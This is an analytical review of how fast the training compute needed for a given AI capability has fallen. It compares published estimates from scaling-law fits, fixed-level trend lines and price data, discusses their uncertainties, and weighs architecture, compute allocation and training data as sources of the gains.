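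A method can also work as intended on one task and fail on another. In the 2021 experiments, a change called transparent attention slightly improved translation, from 26.62 to 26.80 BLEU, but cut the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 54.3. LayerScale, common in vision transformers, lowered the average score of Zhao and colleagues' language model by 0.9 points. Results can differ even between two measures of the same model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax in attention with a function whose weights need not add up to 1, the loss was only 2.4% higher, but the downstream score fell by 16 points. Lack of compute cannot explain a drop that large, because moving the baseline from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, with roughly 2.5 times the compute, raised its score by only 1.6 points.

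A technique that fails at a new model size, as HybridNorm did, can sometimes be repaired if someone thinks the work is worthwhile. In Nvidia's experiments, the usual version of SOAP had brief instabilities in a model with 621 million parameters but recovered. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged. SOAP rotates each gradient before scaling it. To save computation, the standard code updates that rotation only about every ten steps, without using the newest gradient. Updating it at every step, with the newest gradient included, removed the problem. Muon also needed changes before it worked on large models.

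### What small tests with fixed settings leave out

Zhao and colleagues did not tune each modification, because differences in tuning effort could then have explained the results. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser separately, because shared settings can favour one of them. Tests with fixed settings show whether a change helps as soon as a team adds it to its existing recipe, while tests with separate tuning show how much it can help after more work. Even if few changes help with fixed settings, more may help after tuning.

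The architecture tests also used short inputs, with 512 tokens during pre-training in 2021 and 1,024 in 2026. Some newer forms of attention are meant for much longer texts, so their main benefit could not appear in these tests. The training runs were also small. One with 1.2 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/34,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. An improvement whose gain grows with compute could look useless at that scale.

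These experiments also all used text, so they measure how well changes transfer between language models. Transfer from language to proteins or images should be harder, but a technique can suit a new field better than the one it came from. The success rates therefore cannot be applied directly to other modalities.

### Why few successes are enough

A selection effect mostly explains how the low success rate fits with the rapid spread described earlier. Researchers try many ideas, and those that depend on particular code, data or model sizes seldom spread. Methods that work almost anywhere are easy to adopt, so they spread quickly and become well known, and they are mainly what people see in hindsight.

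In 2021, for example, SwiGLU beat the standard activation function on pre-training loss, all three fine-tuning tasks and translation, without slowing the model. RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, also improved all five measures and made training about 5% faster. By 2026 both were part of the unmodified baseline that Zhao and colleagues tried to improve. Later tests are therefore harder to pass, because each new idea has to improve on a baseline that already includes earlier successes.

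A low success rate can still produce steady progress. Suppose researchers test 200 ideas in a year and only five carry over. If each of the five improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.2 and the gains multiply, the total gain is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The compute needed for a given result then halves about every nine months, close to the published estimates for images and text. If three more successes come from another field, the total rises to 1.2⁸, or about 4.3.

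Trying 200 ideas takes relatively little compute because early tests can be small. At 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, the tests would use a total of 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5. Repeated runs and checks at larger sizes would add to this.

The example's weakest assumption is that gains multiply. Zhao and colleagues tested selective attention, which learns to ignore distracting words, and QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, selective attention alone raised the score by 0.4 points and QK-Norm alone by 0.5, but the two together raised it by only 0.2. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are no evidence that the gains add up. At 3 billion parameters, the combination again did no better than QK-Norm alone.

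## How fast the compute needed for a given result has fallen

Researchers estimate how fast a field improves by comparing finished models. They collect each model's release date, training compute and performance, then estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same result. Combining the gains from separate inventions would not show the rate of improvement, because the gains may not multiply and companies publish only some of their methods. For language models, the published central estimates range from the compute needed falling by a factor of about 3 each year to a factor of about 60.

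### Estimates before language models

Katja Grace made an early attempt to measure how fast algorithms improve in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She gathered records for logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. For machine learning she mainly had percentages of correct answers, which are hard to convert into compute savings.

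Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper on language models reviews several later studies of classical computing that also found large gains. In one, researchers ran 2019 logic solvers on 1999 hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better programs had helped about as much as two decades of better machines. Another study covered more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million items, 30–43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had hardly improved.

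Hernandez and Brown applied this kind of measurement to neural networks in 2020. They measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Seven years later, the best network needed 44 times less compute. The requirement had halved about five and a half times, or roughly once every 16 months.

They also found cases where the compute needed fell faster. The transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months. In Go, AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, a program from the year before. OpenAI's second program for the video game Dota 2 surpassed its first with 5 times less compute, a few months later. These cases are weak evidence that a whole field could keep up such a rate for years, because they cover short periods and few systems, and because OpenAI's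 team began the second Dota run with settings it had worked out during the first.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one statistical model to many image classifiers and got the nine-month halving time given earlier. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, restates their result as a fall of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), or 2.5-fold (about 1.8 to 6). According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better algorithms and more compute each accounted for roughly 45% of the progress in image classification, and larger datasets for the other 10%.

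### Following the cheapest model at a fixed level

Hernandez and Brown could rerun old networks because these were small and public. Nobody can afford to do that with today's largest models, so researchers rely on published figures. One way to use them is to follow a single level of performance:

1. Choose a level, such as a score of 20 on some test.
2. Find the first model that reached it, and estimate its training compute.
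3. Add each later model that reached the level with less compute than any model before it.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line. Its slope is the rate of progress.

If one model was trained with compute C₁ and another, released m months later, matched it with C₂, the compute needed fell by a factor of (C₁/C₂)^(12/m) a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two open models from Alibaba this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and took roughly a tenth of the training compute, which gives a factor of 10^(12/7.5), or about 40 a year. The newer model also scored higher, so matching the older one should have taken even less compute.

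Scher, who works at MIRI, applied the full procedure to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests. He fitted a line for every fifth point on the index, and the table shows seven of these lines.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
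|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 times |
| 15 | 6 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | 210 times |
| 35 | 5 | 26 times |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 times |

Scher averaged the slopes of the lines, weighting each line by how much he trusted it. The average was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a 57-fold annual reduction in compute, which he rounds to 60. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction.

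The median is safer than the weighted average, because the line for a score of 45 contributes about 30% of the weighted total. Without that line, and with the other weights unchanged, the average drops from 57 to about 25 times a year. The lines are also less independent than they look. GPT-4 is the first model on every line up to a score of 20, because the weaker models that probably reached those scores earlier had no compute estimate or no score. An error in GPT-4's compute estimate would therefore tilt four lines.

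Other uses of this method have given equally scattered results. In the vision study, the halving time was 7.72 months for an accuracy of 60% on ImageNet, 6.71 months for 80% and 0.67 months for 88%. The last figure would mean that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 250,000 a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues found halving times of 14.9 months for matching the performance of Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher, three models from 2019 to 2021. They therefore preferred a method that doesn't depend on choosing one performance level.

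### Fitting a scaling law with a term for time

The alternative uses all the models, whatever their performance. Researchers start from a scaling law and let its predictions improve with the calendar year. Any difference in predicted loss between two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text in different years, then measures algorithmic progress.

For their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one mostly from newspapers. About 231 of them had all the necessary data. The models dated from 2012 to 2023, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. In simplified form, the equation was:

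L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The new symbols are t, the number of years since a starting date, and a and b, which determine how quickly the two terms shrink as methods improve. The team left out E, the loss that remains at any scale, because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Including it hardly changed the estimated rate of improvement.

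Their fitted values were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. They lead to a yearly rate as follows:

- One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−0.036). To shrink that term equally without better methods, a developer would need e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46 times as much text.
- One year multiplies the parameter term by e^(−0.004), which is worth e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06 times as many parameters.
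- Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a year of progress is worth 2.46 × 1.06, or about 2.6 times the compute.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.6 a year, it halves every 8.7 months. When the team refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This median is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall per year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

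The combined effect of a and b is estimated more reliably than either one alone. Neither differs from zero by a statistically significant amount, but in the resamples one tends to rise when the other falls, so their combined effect stays fairly steady. The result also held when the equation was changed. Among roughly 90 versions, the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, though the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

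Extending the trend over many years is riskier. It implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the data shows a saving anywhere near that large. Ho and colleagues note that few people in 2014 would have trained a language model with an enormous budget, so there is almost no direct comparison. They also warn that some improvements may help only at certain scales.

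### Using a single capability score

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. Most tests of such skills are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues addressed this by combining 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. This scale can compare models tested only on old tests with models tested only on new ones, as long as other models' scores link the two sets of tests.

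They then used the straight-line relation introduced earlier, C = k × log(F) + b, where F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. To find the rate, they first estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, 12 models in all, gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

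Multiplying compute by x adds 0.168 × ln(x) points, so to gain 0.297 points from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9. The paper's central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 6 each year.

The result depends heavily on k, because if k is small, compute has little effect and more of the improvement must come from algorithms.

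| Family used to estimate k | k | Fall in compute per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much. They also estimated k from all the models with known compute, which gave 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7 times a year. But models with larger compute budgets also tend to use better training methods, so this estimate probably attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and time together gave 20 times a year. Finally, they tracked fixed levels of capability, as Scher did, and found rates between 2 and 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

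*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

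Whitfill and colleagues found that, within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon was on average proportional to compute raised to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute made it 2.8 times as long. For the horizon to grow 3.3-fold in a year, effective compute would have to grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or nearly 14 times. If actual training compute grew about fourfold a year, algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Their own estimate of this factor, based on METR's data and Epoch AI's compute estimates, is 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37.

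### The published rates side by side

| Source | Data | Method | Fall per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers at AlexNet's level | Fixed level | 1.7 times | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022 | Image classifiers on ImageNet | Scaling law with time | 2.5 times | 1.8 to 6 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
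| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests on one scale | Slope from model families | 6 times | 1 to 50, across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The same scale | Fixed level | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400, across levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR's time horizons | Slope from model families | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | Fixed level | 16 times (median), 57 times (weighted mean) | 2 to 200 (80%), around his own estimate of 20 |

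Some of the intervals are statistical, some show how results differ between model families or levels, and Scher's is a personal judgement that also takes other studies into account. Still, nearly all of them overlap between about 2 and 6 times a year, and most include a rate of 3.

Part of the difference between 3 and 60 comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, his term for how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after someone first achieves it. A follower knows that the goal is possible and can train on outputs from the leader's model. The studies that fit a curve try to measure how much improved methods contribute at the frontier, where there is nobody to copy. Catch-up could easily be faster. It is more relevant for judging how soon small groups can reproduce a dangerous ability, but less useful for predicting how capable the next leading model will be.

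The studies also cover different periods and stages of training. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, up to 2023. The later studies include some of the benefits of post-training, such as learning to reason at length, but mostly lack figures for the compute that post-training used.

### Whether similar rates are evidence of shared techniques

The compute needed for a given result has halved about every 9 months for images and about every 8.4 months for text. The similarity of these rates is poor evidence that techniques spread between the two fields. Both fields do use Adam, residual connections and the transformer, which surely contributed to progress in each.

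Unrelated fields can improve at the same rate. Linear programming is a classical method for problems such as planning deliveries or production. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found a speed-up of over 1,000 times between 1988 and 1995 from better versions of one program. At that rate, the compute needed halved about every 8.4 months, the same as for language models, without any use of neural networks. Between about 2001 and 2020, linear programming improved only 9-fold, or one halving every six years, so the earlier match depended more on the period than on the field.

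The estimates are also less precise than they look. The interval for the halving time runs from about 4.7 to 14.8 months for vision and from 4.5 to 14.3 for language, so the true rates could differ by a factor of two or three. The two studies are not independent either, because Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both and the language study adapted the vision study's statistical model. Even if the true rates were equal, each field could have sped up separately, since both gained researchers and compute for experiments over the same years.

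Epoch AI's forecasting tool adjusted the vision rate with a "domain transfer multiplier" before applying it to future general-purpose systems, so that the user could assume faster or slower progress. Better evidence of shared techniques would be a jump in one field's efficiency soon after it adopted a method from another. None of these studies can show such a jump, because they estimate average rates over several years.

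### Why the intervals are so wide

The most basic problem is that leading companies seldom disclose their training compute. Outsiders estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the run, or leave the model out. Leaving models out can distort a fixed-level line. For example, the line for a score of 45 on the Intelligence Index begins with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. OpenAI's o1 had reached the same tier earlier, plausibly with less compute, but it is left out because there is no good estimate of how much it used. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. The line therefore drops about tenfold in a week, far more than algorithms could plausibly have improved in that time.

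The fixed-level method also magnifies errors, because it selects the model that used the least compute at each point. If the compute estimate for one model is far too low, that model becomes the record and later models can't beat it. In an early version of his analysis, Scher estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 200 a year, largely because he had the wrong compute figures for two small models, which he then corrected.

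Having few models per line makes this worse. The line for a score of 10 is based on only three models and gives a reduction of 70 times a year. When Scher recalculated it, leaving out one model at a time, the result ranged from 1.2 times to about 10 million times a year. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with, by their estimate, a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating that one-month change to a full year would give a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million times a year.

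A commenter on Scher's post argued that such wild results show the method is unreliable, and suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the headline figure. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that his specific claim was wrong but still thought 16× to 26× was "maybe slightly high", even as a measure of how fast the compute needed to reach a given test score falls.

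Scher and the critic disagreed less about the future. The open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall, while the critic predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall. These forecasts are hard to check because the index has since changed its scale, and the best closed model scored only 60 on it in June 2026. Someone would have to run the newer models on the old set of tests.

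Scores can also rise because developers tune a model for a well-known test, or because the test's questions leak into the training data. Newer models have had more opportunity for both, so they can look more efficient than they are. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests that leading companies report in their announcements with tests that they don't. Models did better on the reported tests by 0.12 points on the capability scale, or two to three months of progress at the frontier, which is small enough to be chance. This is mildly reassuring, but a company could also train for the general style of such tests, which would raise scores on both groups.

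Reasoning models also complicate the measurement, because the extra compute they use to answer each question does not count as training compute. When a small reasoning model matches a larger model that answers immediately, part of the apparent saving in training compute is instead spent on answering questions. Scher considers this unimportant for judging dangerous abilities, because running a model costs little compared with the budgets of many people who might misuse it. It matters more for ordinary commercial work, where a customer may need millions of answers.

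### Developers who differ in the same year

A more technical objection applies mainly to the studies that fit a curve to many developers' models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 study treats the quality of algorithms as depending only on the date. Mertens and colleagues found that it also differs a good deal between developers at any one time. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, or less, the fitted curve will mix the effect of algorithms with the effect of compute.

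Suppose that ten times as much compute really adds 10 points to a score, and that better methods add 10 points a year at any fixed budget. A year of algorithmic progress then has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. Now suppose a regression compares two developers in the same year, one with ten times the other's compute.

| Recipe of the developer with more compute | Observed difference in score | Estimated progress per year |
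|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 10 points | 10^(10/10) = 10 times |
| Better by 5 points | 15 points | 10^(10/15) = 4.6 times |
| Worse by 5 points | 5 points | 10^(10/5) = 100 times |

In the second row, the regression attributes to compute 5 points that came from a better recipe. This overstates the effect of compute, so the yearly gain from algorithms appears equivalent to a smaller increase in compute than it really is. In the third row, the error is reversed. A larger dataset would not help, because it would contain the same confounding.

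It is unclear which of these errors is more common. Rich companies can hire the best researchers, but a company with few chips has a stronger reason to be efficient. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

Estimating the effect of compute within one family of models largely avoids the problem, because one developer trained the whole family with the same recipe. The 2025 studies by Ho and colleagues and Whitfill and colleagues both do this. But their estimates depend on two or three families, which may not be typical. Meta, for example, trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter than the smaller ones. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, a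 single slope fitted their data better, explaining 95% of the variation within families instead of 91%.

### A best guess

In February 2026, Anson Ho collected these results and estimated that the total training compute needed for a given result, including post-training, was falling by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He added that his answer might change from one day to the next. He also recalculated the 2024 study's interval with updated data and got a much wider one, a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

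Ho believes the compute needed for a given result falls at least severalfold a year, partly because of a direct comparison between two OpenAI models, which doesn't require fitting a trend across many developers. The open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's models that don't reason at length, Ho estimated a 2- to 5-fold gain a year. That is below his central figure of 10-fold, and it relies on a single test that developers know well.

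An interval of 2 to 50 times a year includes very different outcomes. At 2 times a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a quarter as much in two years, which is still beyond all but the largest companies. At 50 times, it would take 1/2,500 as much, or 4 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that algorithms are improving, but too weak to support a plan that depends on a particular rate, such as 3 or 10 times a year.

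### The cost of running a model

Prices are another record of progress, and companies have to tell customers their prices even when they keep their training compute secret. Most charge by the token, so the simplest approach is to track the lowest price per token at a fixed level of performance. Scher did this with the same index and found that prices fell by a factor of 37 a year on the median line and 82 a year on his weighted average. He also cites Epoch AI's figures, which show prices falling by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year for three levels of ability.

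Price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B and costs a similar amount per token, but it is more expensive to use because it writes much longer answers. Customers care about the cost of a finished task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If a new model costs a fifth as much per token but writes four times as many tokens and succeeds equally often, a finished task costs only 20% less.

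*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, accounts for the number of tokens by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. As Scher reports, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price per token fell much faster, which suggests that longer answers have offset much of the saving.

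Even the price of a finished task reflects more than better algorithms. Chips do more work per dollar each year, and a seller may cut its profit margin when a rival appears. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and his co-authors looked only at open models, which any company can host, so no single seller controls the price. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining improvement was about 3 times a year. Suppose the price of a task falls 6-fold. If hardware and shrinking margins each account for a factor of 1.4, better algorithms account for the remaining 6/(1.4 × 1.4), or about 3.1.

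This remainder, which corresponds to a halving time of 7½ months, is close to other well-known figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with the 8-month halving time from the 2024 study and with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a 4-fold improvement a year, or a halving time of 6 months. The three figures agree less than they seem to, because the first is about the compute needed to run a model, the second is about pre-training up to 2023, and the third is an informal guess by someone with access to private data.

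The cost of running a model can fall even as the compute used to train it rises. The compute needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a company that expects many customers has good reason to train a smaller model for longer. Suppose a model with a quarter of the parameters gives equally good answers if it trains on five times as much text. Training it takes 25% more compute (0.25 × 5 = 1.25), but producing each token takes a quarter as much. The price could then fall 4-fold without any new algorithm, even though reaching the same result took more training compute.

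## What the measured gains are made of

Anson Ho describes a puzzle in Epoch AI's newsletter that follows from his best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of DeepSeek-V3. Yet both models are transformers that predict the next token. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design and newer forms of attention and position encoding, but nobody has shown that such changes produce a gain close to that size.

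Ho thinks that a few improvements whose gains grow with compute explain part of the difference, and that better training data explains much of the rest. Post-training may account for some of it too.

### Small gains from most refinements

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study's trend implies. To measure how much each component improved compute efficiency, they built a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one.

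| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 times |
| Rotary position encoding | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 times |
| Normalisation before each operation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
| Smooth "cosine" fall in learning rate | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 times |

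These gains overlap substantially. When the team restored four older components at once to imitate the 2017 transformer, the results from testing each component separately predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the car it was built for. Removing parts one by one from a recipe designed around them therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

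The team also found the modern transformer to be 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017. Multiplying this by rough figures from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs (2 times), better datasets (3 times) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6 times) gives a total of about 76, which is 290 times too small to account for the 22,000.

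### Two improvements that grow with compute

All of those tests were at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny fraction of a modern budget. To see whether the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted this curve to each family:

L = 1.9 + A/C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. An LSTM would need about 24 times the compute to get the same 19% cut, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold each time its compute increases tenfold. The imitation of the 2017 transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

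In the first version of the paper, from 2025, the transformer's gain was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The total gain from all changes was over 20,000 times when extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP, and two changes accounted for 91% of it. A 2026 revision gives lower figures. The table shows the revision's breakdown for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team takes as the leading training budget in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each change's share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

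| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row concerns how developers divide a compute budget, since a larger model leaves less compute for reading text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on size. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at similar rates, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the benefit from the DeepMind team's scaling law:

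L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The next table applies the two rules to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, with rounded results.

| Rule | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 2.12 |

The older rule produces a large model trained on too little data. By following the newer one, a developer could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. This gain also grows with scale. The two rules perform about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, but the same formulas give a gain of about 7 times at 10²³ and 18 times at 10²⁴. That may be why the mistake lasted two years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that it mattered little until training runs became very large, and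 that finding it took many expensive runs.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The weak point of this account is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. The transformers in the tests used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, so Epoch AI describes the step to 10²³ as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Over that range, small errors in the slope cause very large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Their revision alone cut the estimate by about half, from 6,930 to 3,360.

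The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope. Other evidence on the slope is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech, while in 2022 Bansal and colleagues found little difference between translation models built purely from transformers and ones that included an LSTM. The transformer's advantage very probably grows with compute, but estimates of its size at today's compute levels are close to guesses.

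The gain from mixture-of-experts models, supposedly constant, may also grow with compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers on these models. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but both papers find that the gain rises with compute. Both estimates are well above the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues used.

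Even if all of this is right, it solves only part of Ho's puzzle. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are both transformers, so the 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM cannot explain the difference between them. It also cannot explain why models kept matching GPT-4 with less and less compute after 2023, because by then the leading developers were all using transformers and had read about Chinchilla.

### Better training data

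*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that data accounts for most of the recent gains. Its main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on much more text, including large amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models) on mathematics, code and factual questions. Beren suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure material that no benchmark covers, such as forum posts from 2008.

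Spending on data is a further clue to what the gains are made of. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from AI developers. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers. The industry also builds copies of popular websites to train models on tasks.

Beren admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) did roughly that in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

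They trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best balance of model size and data each time. They measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss would have been a poor measure because a model does better on text like its own training data.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
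| Newer data only | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer recipe only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The combined gain of 15, calculated from the yearly rate, is again smaller than the product of the two separate gains, which is 44. Patel and Han nonetheless found that data and recipe had largely independent effects on the scores themselves. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

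The experiment supports Beren's claim for small models, but it may exaggerate the role of data in large ones. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large one, which can train on poor text without much harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Recipe changes may also matter more at scale, because many of them keep a very large run stable or make it fit in memory, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure those benefits. But the experiment may also understate the role of data, because Patel and Han tested no synthetic text or expert-written answers, which may be the most valuable data that companies now have.

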